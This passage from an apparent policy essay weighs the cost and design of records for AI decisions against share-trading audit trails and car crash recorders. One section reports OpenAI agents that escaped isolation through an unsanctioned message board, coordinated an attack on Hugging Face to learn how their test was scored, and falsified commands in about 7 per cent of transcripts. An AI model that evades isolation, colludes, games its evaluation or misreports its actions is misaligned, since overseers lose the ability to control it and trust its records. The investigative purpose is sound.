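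The delay still covered more than the missing standards required. A bank or employer does not need a technical standard to keep its existing log files for six months, and a provider does not need one to store its signed test reports. The EU could have started these duties in August 2026 and postponed only the requirements that depended on a standard. Authorities might have struggled to enforce the duties at first, but the records would have existed.

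This choice harms people whom the software rejects in the meantime. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief from the October before the amendment, argued that simplification should mean clearer rules, fewer loopholes and less overlap, without weakening fundamental rights. By that test, the simplified documentation form is reasonable. The exemption for older systems is much harder to defend, since it can leave an applicant without a log for years after the standards arrive.

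The new timetable could also be tight. The logs are meant partly to support monitoring of systems after release, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on that monitoring. If it publishes at the deadline, providers of hiring and credit software will have three months to adapt before their duties begin.

### What six months of logs would catch

Six months of logs are enough to investigate most technical faults. Anthropic found and repaired its three serving faults of August 2025 within about six weeks of the first one, so six-month logs would have covered all of them. A deployer that noticed a sudden jump in rejections could easily compare the weeks before and after it.

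Individual complaints take longer. The loan applicant who was refused in March and complained in November would have missed a six-month log by two months. How quickly people usually complain about automated decisions is unknown. If complaints arrive after a year on average, and someone who has not yet complained is equally likely to do so in any month, about 39 per cent of complaints would arrive within six months and about 88 per cent within the 25-month retention period that Regulation B sets for American consumer loans.

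Six months of logs may be too little to detect discrimination against a small group. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications a year, 40 of them from a minority group. Its software selects half of the other applicants but only 30 per cent of this group. Six months of logs would record 6 selections out of 20. Even if the software treated everyone alike, chance would produce a result that low about 6 per cent of the time. A year of logs would record 12 out of 40, and a result that low would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The employer could avoid this problem by saving totals for each group before deleting the individual logs, but the retention rules don't require it to.

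The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, and Article 19 sets the same rule for providers. An authority could reasonably decide that hiring software needs two years. Until one does, firms will be tempted to keep logs for only six months. They can also cite EU data protection law, which may require them to delete personal data sooner. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a firm that deleted its logs after six months wanted to protect applicants or save money. Some firms may not keep logs for even six months. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized deployers often cannot prove that their retention policies cover their AI systems.

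Bias testing has a similar conflict. The amended Act lets firms process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects applicants from misuse of their data, but an auditor who doubts the test three years later cannot repeat it. She would have to trust the figures in the provider's signed report, which the provider must keep for ten years under Article 18.

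The gap is widest for systems under the AI Office, the EU body that supervises products built on a company's own general-purpose model. If an AI developer sold hiring software based on its own model, the office could fine it up to five years after a violation, but the developer could have deleted the relevant logs six months after the violation. The office can order the developer to preserve data the office needs to assess compliance, but the order can't recover logs that the developer has already deleted.

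## Compulsory records in share trading and cars

The cost of the AI Act's logging rules has only been forecast so far, but two American record-keeping mandates have long cost histories. The Consolidated Audit Trail collects nearly every order and trade in US shares and listed options, and its initial 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. Event data recorders save a few seconds of data around a car crash. A recent rule requiring much longer recordings will add between $0.87 and $2.20 to the cost of each car.

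### How the audit trail follows an order

For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated trading by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. The SEC still uses an electronic version of these "blue sheets" that dates from the late 1980s. This version lists completed trades but not orders that traders changed or cancelled. Settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000 produced fuller audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options, but neither covered the whole market. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error.

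In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Orders Operating Cost Cuts to CAT* (2025) traces the Consolidated Audit Trail to that event. The SEC proposed the trail later that month, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that they had finished building it.

Suppose an investor orders 500 shares. Her broker sends the order to an exchange, which fills 300, and she cancels the rest. The broker reports receiving the order and passing it on. The exchange reports receiving it, executing part of it and cancelling the remainder. The reports include the share's symbol, the price, the size and whether the investor is buying or selling, among other terms. They are due by 8 a.m. the next day. The central database then links the reports by matching the order numbers that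 each firm used, a method called a daisy chain, and gives the sequence a single identifier. Firms have until the third day to correct errors, and regulators get the finished sequence by the sixth day.

A separate code identifies the customer, so an investigator can follow someone who trades through several brokers. This helps catch spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders she intends to cancel. The blue sheets record only completed trades, so they omit the cancelled orders.

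### Why it cost four times the estimate

| Estimate or budget | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | Over $248 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | About $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | About $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | About $156 million |
| 2026 budget, revised in spring | $147 million |

The last figure comes from CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026). The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, own CAT LLC, which runs the trail. The budgets leave out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their own reports, a figure the SEC was still asking them for in April 2026. Building the system had already cost over $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

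The SEC's main error was to underestimate volume. The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion in 2024. Options quotes grew especially fast, from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, use computers to revise their quotes whenever prices move.

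Each record cost less than expected. The SEC's estimate works out at $3.82 per million records, while the first 2025 budget, divided by 2024's volume, gives $1.61. Most of the money went on computing. The May version of CAT LLC's *2025 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) put cloud hosting at $36 million to $41 million a quarter, about two-thirds of the total if that rate continued.

Volume explains only part of the cost, because the operators later found about $100 million of savings. Some came from better engineering and others from keeping less data or doing less with it.

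### What the SEC let the exchanges drop

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Less processing of options market makers' quotes; cheaper storage for raw data after 15 days | Cost |
| September 2025 | Later deadlines for linking orders, less reprocessing of late reports, looser requirements for a search tool | Cost |
| January 2026 | Customers' names, addresses and years of birth no longer collected | Mainly privacy |
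| January 2026 | No reports of certain replies to requests for a price | Cost and difficulty greater than the value to regulators |
| March 2026 | Permission to delete all data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months | Cost |

These decisions are better evidence of cost pressure than anything machine learning firms have published about their own records. The SEC described several of the changes as cost savings at the time, and spending fell afterwards. A December 2025 revision of CAT LLC's *2025 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) cut the cloud hosting figure by $37 million and reported that early savings had exceeded estimates. An investigator who suspects a market maker of manipulating quotes may now have six months to request those quotes, which is also the minimum period for keeping logs under the EU's AI Act.

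Dropping a record can also move the cost elsewhere. In 2025 the exchanges asked for comments on abolishing the customer code. Some brokers' representatives objected, even though brokers would have had one less thing to report. Without the code, regulators would have to send brokers more requests for information, which also cost money to answer.

Industry cost estimates also need checking. The exchanges wanted a permanent exemption from reporting spoken offers on trading floors, and commenters had assumed that every floor participant would need a full-time employee to report them. The SEC thought firms could find cheaper methods, since floor traders already carry electronic devices, and postponed the requirement until July 2030.

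### The dispute over who pays

Under a model that the SEC approved in 2023, the exchanges and FINRA paid a third of the cost, the buyer's broker a third and the seller's broker a third. Brokers complained that they had no vote on the budget. The SEC could not give them one, because a federal court ruled in 2022 that the law does not allow brokers to vote on committees of this type. FINRA also complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes.

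The exchanges could also charge their third to the brokers, and the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, noted that they could pass on all their costs this way. On 25 July 2025 the court struck down the funding model in a case brought by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) describes the ruling as a rejection of how the SEC had allocated the costs. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes a narrower ruling, in which the judges did not object to the three-way split but faulted the SEC for not justifying the pass-through and for leaving actual costs out of its economic analysis.

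The trail survived, but CAT LLC stopped billing brokers in November 2025 and drew on its reserves. It warned that it might not be able to continue without a new funding model, and that nobody should assume the exchanges would lend it money. In March 2026 the SEC restored the three-way split until March 2028 and barred exchanges from creating new fees to pass their share directly to brokers. Exchanges may still recover their share indirectly through other fees. Citadel and the association sued again, with support from the industry's main trade group, according to SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

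The fees depend on the number of shares traded, or the equivalent in options contracts, so they do little to discourage the activity that fills the database. A market maker that sends a million quotes pays the same as one that sends a thousand if their trades are identical. The original plan would have based most brokers' fees on message traffic. The SEC has asked whether fees should again reflect the burden each firm places on the system.

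Firms tend to keep too few records when no one requires them to, but the audit trail suggests that a regulator can require too many. The SEC decided what the trail had to contain but did not pay for it, so it had less reason to ask whether each additional record was worth the money.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Citadel, FINRA, Nasdaq and several others had supported public funding, and that comments are due by 25 January 2027. Better Markets, a watchdog group, wants the SEC to secure the money before taking control, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

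Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, puts the intended saving at more than $100 million a year. Subtracting that from the current budget would leave less than $47 million, below even the 2016 estimate, so the saving is more believable if it includes cuts already made. Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which charge their brokers, who charge their customers.

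### What a car records before a crash

A car's event data recorder works on a much smaller scale. During driving, it stores measurements such as speed, braking and throttle position in temporary memory and continually overwrites them. If an impact exceeds a set threshold or an airbag goes off, the recorder copies the last few seconds of data into permanent memory. It needs backup power to finish because the crash may cut off the battery.

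The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, standardised these devices in *Event Data Recorders* (2006). The rule sets requirements for data accuracy, storage, retrieval and crash survival, but applies only to cars that have a recorder. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, says over 99 per cent of vehicles have one.

The original rule required five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA (2024) extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings for each measurement from about 10 to 200. Five seconds of data often missed how a crash began, such as a driver rolling through a stop sign. NHTSA expects 20 seconds to capture up to 95 per cent of the stages of crossing an intersection. More frequent readings should also show brief events, such as a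 driver pressing the wrong pedal.

According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the upgrade costs $0.87 per car if new software is enough and $2.20 if the car also needs new hardware. The industry's yearly total is $13.26 million to $33.52 million, which implies about 15.2 million cars. These figures exclude the rest of the recorder. NHTSA could not put a value on the benefits, because it cannot tell how many lives a safety improvement would have saved without the extra data.

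### Why a $2 upgrade needed four more years

All new cars with recorders were due to make the longer recording from 1 September 2027. Carmakers and engineers petitioned against the date, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) proposed a delay. The final version, published in May 2026, requires 25 per cent of each large manufacturer's cars with recorders to comply from September 2028. That share rises by 25 percentage points a year, reaching 100 per cent in September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

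Manufacturers were more concerned about timing than about the $2.20 per car, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the price of a $30,000 car and cannot explain a delay of this length. Suppliers said that a longer recording might need larger capacitors for backup power, which could change the circuit board, its housing and the space for it in the car, and might require new crash tests. Making these changes to a model already in production costs far more than including them in the next redesign. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the upgrade needed only minor software changes and a little more memory.

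NHTSA sided with the manufacturers and estimated that the delay would save them between $35.54 million and $89.82 million. Those totals equal two and a half years of the ordinary upgrade cost, so they seem to reflect the savings from installing cheaper recorders for longer, with nothing added for avoiding a rushed redesign. If manufacturers do no more than the rule requires, the delay will leave about 38 million cars with the shorter recording.

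The rule applies only to cars with recorders, so manufacturers could also avoid it by disabling the devices. The main carmakers' association warned that firms unable to redesign in time could do this. NHTSA took the warning seriously, since a car without a working recorder gives investigators even less than one with five seconds of data. The same problem could arise with any law that sets a high standard for AI logs but lets firms choose whether to keep them.

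### Two designs compared

| | Audit trail | Event data recorder |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Nearly every order, change, cancellation and trade | A few seconds around a serious crash |
| Where | One central database | Each car |
| Who pays first | Exchanges and brokers | Carmaker |
| Who can read it | The SEC, exchanges and FINRA | The car's owner or lessee, and others under legal exceptions |

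Much of the difference in cost comes from when each system records. A car that someone drives for an hour a day runs for about 1.3 million seconds a year. If it crashes once, the new recorders will keep 20 of those seconds. The audit trail has to keep the whole year's orders, because nobody knows in advance which ones will turn out to be part of a fraud.

A central database is expensive, but share trading has a good reason to use one, because an order can pass through several firms that each hold only part of the record. In most crashes, a car's own recorder holds much of what an investigator needs to know about how the car was driven. A loan decision falls between the two. The lender can store most of the evidence, but a faulty input may have come from a credit bureau. Linked reference numbers, like those used for share orders, would let an auditor match the lender's file with the bureau's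 without copying both into a national database.

Local storage also limits the damage from a leak, because a thief would have to reach cars one at a time. The head of the American Securities Association called the share-trading audit trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and Randall reports that a lapse involving sensitive data at the SEC strengthened calls to remove investors' identifiers. But a record in a single car is easier to lose, and an engineers' group warned NHTSA that someone with access to the car's diagnostic port might delete it.

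Carmakers design the recorder and pay for it, at least until they can add the cost to the car's price. This gives them a strong reason to keep it cheap, which the designers of the share-trading audit trail lacked, but also a reason to record as little as the rule allows. AI providers are in the same position as carmakers.

### A wrongful rejection does not set off an airbag

A car's crash recorder is cheap because a sensor can detect a crash within a fraction of a second. When a machine learning system wrongly refuses a loan, its software detects no fault. The first sign of a mistake may be a complaint, and many applicants who are treated unfairly never complain.

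A complaint usually comes too late to serve as the trigger for saving records. Suppose our lender overwrote its records every 30 days unless someone complained. If the applicant refused in March complained in November, her records would be gone. To help her, the lender would have to record continuously and keep every record for at least eight months.

The lender could instead save a record only when the model refuses someone, which software can easily detect. That would help with individual complaints but could hide discrimination. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply, and the model refuses 100 of each. The saved records would contain equal numbers of men and women, although the model refused 25 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. An auditor would also need the approvals, or at least the totals for each group, just as an investigator of spoofing needs the cancelled orders as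 well as the trades. Recording only refusals would also miss a customer who got the loan at an unfairly high price.

Triggers work for faults that software can recognise. When Anthropic's servers put Thai characters into English answers in August 2025, a simple check could have saved the details of those requests. The same check would not have caught the requests that went to the wrong servers, because most of the answers looked normal.

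A car's recorder also cannot answer every question about automated driving. Engineers have designed a separate device that records when a person or the software was in control, much like the record of human edits in the loan case. The engineers' group asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for the device, but NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it was amending. International negotiations may eventually lead to a requirement for such a device.

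The audit trail's budget is a poor guide to what continuous recording would cost most users of machine learning. A lender with a million applications a year makes fewer decisions in that year than the trail receives records in an average second of a trading day. The lender can afford to keep every record, so it doesn't need a trigger. A chat service with hundreds of millions of users would find this harder because it has far more text to store.

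## A minimum record and its price

What a chat service would pay to keep every record depends on what each record contains. For most systems, the minimum record needs eight fields if an outsider is to reconstruct a disputed output from it:

| Field | What it contains | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | A unique number that the customer also receives | Whether a complaint and a log entry concern the same decision |
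| Time | When the request arrived and when the answer left | Whether the decision came before or after a change to the system |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model and the standing instructions sent with each request | Whether the firm used the system it had tested |
| Settings | Cutoff, temperature, effort level, type of server | Whether a setting caused the result |
| Input | Everything the model received, including retrieved documents | Whether the model worked from correct facts |
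| Output | The complete text or score | What the model recommended |
| Human edits | The change, with a name and a reason | Whether the model or an employee decided |
| Link to test results | The address of the test report in force that day | Whether the firm had reason to expect the fault |

The prompt version needs its own entry because a firm can change a model's standing instructions without changing the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited most of Claude Code's final answers to 100 words. The settings should include the type of server because only some of Anthropic's servers gave worse answers in August 2025.

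SE-ML warns that without the input, tracing a decision is "almost inconceivable". Some New York employers overwrote their old bias audits, so the link to test results should lead to a dated copy that nobody can overwrite.

A genuine record can still be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a survey of 3,413 public web addresses that excluded 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. A digital fingerprint of such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page. The output field should therefore include a one-byte flag showing whether the log captured everything.

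One applicant's record also cannot show that a lender treats women worse than men, since that takes the records of all applicants.

### One million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At about four bytes per token, the text of each request and its response takes eight kilobytes. Another kilobyte is plenty for the other fields. The service then stores nine gigabytes of new records a day, or 1.62 terabytes over 180 days, which is roughly the minimum period for keeping logs under the EU's AI Act.

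The storage price in the table comes from *Amazon S3*, AWS's price page for its cloud storage, and applies to tables that staff can search. The prices for taking in and indexing logs come from *Pricing*, the price page of Datadog, which sells log management. The last three prices come from a list Datadog published earlier in 2026. All the Datadog prices assume annual billing.

| Item | Price | Cost per month |
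|---|---|---|
| Storing 1,620 gigabytes | $0.0265 per gigabyte | $43 |
| Taking in 270 gigabytes of new logs | $0.10 per gigabyte | $27 |
| Indexing 180 million stored records | $0.60 per million | $108 |
| Scanning new logs for sensitive data | $0.30 per gigabyte | $81 |
| Security monitoring of 30 million new records | $5 per million | $150 |
| Log of what staff do in the logging system | 2% of the Datadog bill | $7 |
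| Total | | $416 |

This comes to about $5,000 a year, or $14 per million requests. For debugging, engineers would want the most recent 15 days kept in a faster index, which would add $51 a month.

Saving each record as a separate file could raise the bill considerably. AWS charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes, which would come to $150 a month, more than three times the cost of storing the records. Bundling 1,000 records into each file reduces this to 15 cents. Separate files would also cost more to keep in some of Amazon's slower, discounted storage, where AWS bills every file as at least 128 kilobytes, about 14 times the size of one record. Even at half the price per gigabyte, that storage would cost about seven times as much as regular storage.

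The cost of running the model varies much more. Suppose the service rents a model at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Each request costs 0.4 cents, so a million requests cost $4,000. The records add $14, or 0.35 per cent. If the model cost one-twentieth as much, they would add 7 per cent.

A simple credit-scoring model is so cheap to run that keeping its records could cost more than running it. But a lender with a million applications a year would pay little more than a dollar a month for records of this size, so their cost as a percentage of the model's running cost would be a poor guide to whether the lender could afford them.

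### Staff, security and privacy

Someone has to check that the log still works after each update, decide who may read it, and find the right records when a customer complains. Suppose this takes a quarter of an engineer's time and a tenth of a privacy lawyer's, each costs $200,000 a year full-time, and the firm pays $20,000 for a yearly security test. The total is $90,000 a year, or 18 times the bill for storage, indexing and monitoring.

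Including staff, the records cost about $95,000 a year, or 6.5 per cent of the $1.46 million the service spends on its model. The staff figures are guesses. A firm that already keeps good logs for debugging would need less staff time, and one that has to add logging to old software would need more in the first year.

Keeping 180 million records also creates a risk of leaks. If a leak would cost the firm $5 million, and keeping the records raised the chance of one by a percentage point a year, the expected cost would be $50,000 a year, ten times the bill from AWS and Datadog. Legal discovery could add to this, and neither risk appears on a price list. A firm can almost certainly afford to store the minimum record, but it may be right to consider the record too dangerous to keep.

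### A firm with 2,000 requests a day

A small firm that sells CV-ranking software might handle 2,000 requests a day. Six months of records take up 3.2 gigabytes, and storage, indexing and monitoring cost 83 cents a month at the same prices. Renting the model costs $8 a day, or $2,920 a year.

Staff time does not shrink in proportion to the size of the service. If an engineer who costs $800 a day spends one day a month on the records, the firm pays $9,600 a year, more than three times what it spends on the model. That is 1.3 cents per request, about 50 times what the large service pays.

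A firm with $1 million in revenue could still afford the record, since $9,600 is about 1 per cent of revenue. But its owner has to give up 12 days of engineering that could have gone into the product. The startup whose board preferred another data scientist to a risk manager faced a similar choice. Software that created the record without an engineer's attention would help the owner, but cheaper storage would not.

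### An agent with a 330-page transcript

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using other software at each step. Suppose one task takes 200 steps and each step produces five kilobytes of new text, such as a command and its result. The full transcript would be one megabyte, or about 330 pages.

A simple logging system could make the record 100 times larger. At every step, the agent normally sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the system logs each input in full, it saves 5 kilobytes at the first step, 10 at the second and 1,000 at the 200th. The total is 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100,500 kilobytes, or about 100 megabytes. If the system saves only the new text at each step and a reference to the previous step, an auditor can rebuild every input from one megabyte.

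At 10,000 tasks a day, six months of compact transcripts take up 1.8 terabytes and cost $48 a month to store. The repetitive version takes up 180 terabytes and costs about $4,800 a month.

An agent's log also needs fields that a chatbot's does not. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises advice to record which agent acted, which person authorised it, what data it used and how sensitive they were, what operation it performed, and whether that operation passed the firm's policy check. The system should log each event as it happens, since an agent may crash before finishing its task.

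Collecting the record takes some computing time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' work, cites measurements in which the delay per machine was 4.56 seconds in one setup and 2.19 in another, however much work the agent did. If every task started on a new machine, a delay of 2.19 seconds would add 22 per cent to a ten-second task but only 0.06 per cent to an hour-long one. The proportional delay would therefore be smallest for long tasks, which most need a record.

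### What outsiders learned from 1,300 transcripts

Three outside researchers later examined transcripts from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

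The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that started the board and another that handed out hundreds of assignments. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so the researchers could also examine motives, which Hugging Face's own server logs could hardly have shown. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the software scored their test, not to steal the answers.

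The transcripts were less reliable as evidence of what the agents had done. About 7 per cent contained falsified commands, where the agent had run something different from what the transcript showed. The researchers saw only small-scale falsification. An auditor can detect falsification more easily if the machine that runs the commands keeps its own log, which the agent cannot access.

The researchers also had to reconstruct message times, and they could not find out why many agents stopped early on 12 July. A reliable clock and a field for why each task ended would have cost almost nothing.

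Reading the transcripts cost far more than storing them. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits paid for experiments. OpenAI did not publish the transcripts' exact length, but if each were ten megabytes, storing them all would cost about 34 cents a month.

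The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, and found that the agents were often unreliable. Using more AI readers may not solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that models from the same family tend to miss the same faults. If the correlation between the misses of any two reviewers is *ρ*, then *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two.

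### Four levels of outside audit

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment, but most outside auditors will have to charge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, relies less on the company's statements and can be more confident in the conclusion. The cost estimates in the table come from the paper, which describes them as very uncertain. The last column compares them with annual revenue of $500 million.

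| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and sees limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | 0.06–0.12% |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on key systems, samples training and testing logs, and interviews staff | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the whole company for years, with access to all models and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | 1% if the cost is $5 million |
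| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | 1% if the cost is $5 million |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that ordinary tests reveal, but it can't show whether staff follow the company's written procedures. An AAL-2 audit can detect sloppy practice and selective reporting of good results. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch most deliberate concealment. When Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

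They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, but the prices they give are high enough that auditing does not look cheap.

At the lowest level, an audit costs at least as much as three years of records for the service with a million requests a day. An auditor needs some of those records, and the audit will take longer and cost more if the company has to recreate test results or work out which version was running.

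### Who the New York and Illinois laws cover

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced a test based on computing power with this revenue threshold, which California also uses. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

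A developer just above the threshold could easily afford an AAL-1 audit and probably an AAL-2 audit. An AI company with $500 million in revenue may still lose money, but even $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of that revenue. For a developer with $10 million in revenue, an AAL-1 audit would cost 3 to 6 per cent of revenue, which is a good reason for a threshold. The drawback is that a small company's model could be just as dangerous.

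However, the RAISE Act does not require an audit. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Our lender would therefore have no duties under the Act, even if it used a frontier model to help assess applicants.

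Illinois went further in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first US law to require audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers above the same revenue threshold must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result.

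The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes publishing and following a safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them at its offices and may prohibit taking notes or making copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General.

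The law does not set an assurance level. A careful review of documents and internal controls might satisfy it without the tests that Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-1, so the price could be below $300,000. But Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to have both the technical knowledge and the independence the law requires, and that shortage could push the price above $300,000 at first.

The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By the same calculation as for New York City's hiring law, a $300,000 audit is worth buying if skipping it carries more than a 30 per cent chance of a $1 million fine. New York employers could ignore their law because the city could not tell who needed an audit. Illinois should be able to tell much more easily, because there are few large frontier developers and they must register and submit a report every year.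 A developer trying to save money would do better to buy a superficial audit than to skip the audit altogether.

The developer must keep the full audit report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. The section on audits does not require the developer to log individual outputs. So even if an Illinois audit found that a company followed its safety framework, a customer with a complaint might learn nothing about the answer she received.

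### Cheaper records and what they lose

A firm that can't afford the full record, or doesn't want to hold so much personal data, could keep less. The table applies the storage price above to the service with a million requests a day.

| Design | Data stored | Storage per month | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record for six months | 1,620 GB | $43 | Everything after six months |
| Full record for 1% of requests | 16 GB | $0.43 | 99 in 100 individual disputes |
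| Text for 30 days, other fields for 25 months | 1,000 GB | $27 | After a month, what the model read and wrote |
| Fingerprints instead of text, for six months | 180 GB | $5 | The text, unless someone else has a copy |
| Records held by a vendor | None at the firm | Part of the vendor's price | Human edits, and control over deletion |

Sampling 1 per cent of records would reduce the bill from AWS and Datadog by about $4,900 a year, but the firm would still have to pay an engineer to maintain the log. A more sensible way to save money is to keep every record and index none of them. Datadog charges $0.10 per compressed gigabyte to search an archive, so searching one day's records would cost at most 90 cents, and searching the full six months would cost at most $162. Searches would be slower, which matters to an engineer during an outage but not to an applicant who has already waited eight months.

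Keeping the text for a shorter time than the other fields is a good compromise for a chat service. In the example, the firm stores less data but can still tell two years later which version and settings produced an answer, and whether an employee changed it. A leak would also expose far fewer private conversations. However, a user who may want to complain about a conversation later has to save her own copy.

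This would be a bad choice for a lender. An applicant who complains in November needs to know whether the model had her correct income in March, and the lender would have deleted the text that shows this. Regulation B would also require the lender to keep much of that text for 25 months. Applicants are few and their loan records are small, so deleting the records early saves almost nothing.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a text. Even a small change to the text gives a different code. If the firm deletes a conversation but keeps its hash, and the customer has kept a copy, anyone can check whether her copy is genuine. If she hasn't kept one, the hash can't be used to recover the conversation. But if the text is only a credit score between 300 and 850, someone can hash all 551 possible scores and see which one matches, unless the firm adds a secret random value to the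 score before hashing it.

Hashes are more useful when added to the full record, in a chain that makes later changes detectable. At the speed *AuditWeave* measured, one processor core could add a day's million entries to the chain in about 22 seconds. But a dishonest firm could alter an old entry and recalculate every hash after it, producing a new chain with no visible break. At the same speed, rebuilding all six months would take about 67 minutes.

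The firm can prevent this by sending the latest hash to someone outside it every day. If it later rewrites the chain, the new hashes won't match the ones the outsider holds. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could falsify it. The lowest grade is an agent's own account of what it did. Next come logs that the agent cannot alter but the company can. Records rank higher if an outside witness holds their hashes, because the company cannot then change them unnoticed. The highest grade goes to records from protected hardware that stops the company from inventing them.

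Daily hashes would cost a firm very little, and they would have answered some of the doubts about evidence that firms control. But they would not show that an entry was true when the firm wrote it. If a lender logged the wrong model version, the hash chain would preserve the error.

Proving which model ran takes much more data. *IMMACULATE* would have the provider save the model's internal scores, which in the example take up about 500 kilobytes per answer, or 90 terabytes over six months. The provider could delete them after a set period if the user has not asked for an audit. Keeping them for a week would take 3.5 terabytes and cost $93 a month. Once the scores are deleted, an auditor would have to trust the version number in the log.

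Small firms would gain most from shared vendor records, because the vendor does the engineering once for everyone. If 500 customers split the $95,000 that the large service spends on its records, each would pay $190 a year, while the small firm would pay $9,600 to keep its own. Some of the tools already exist. *NovaFabric* lists Amazon's instructions for logging the model calls customers make through its Bedrock service.

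A vendor usually cannot see what happens after it returns an answer. If a recruiter overrides a score, or the employer sets a cutoff in its own software, the employer has to record that itself and attach the vendor's request identifier. The vendor may go bankrupt, or delete its logs after six months when the customer needs them for two years. A contract can set the retention period, but a small customer has little power to negotiate it.

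The vendor also has a conflict of interest in a dispute about its own model, since it would be handing over evidence against itself. The customer can reduce this problem by saving the hash of each record on the day it receives the answer. At 32 bytes each, a year of the small firm's hashes would take up about 23 megabytes.
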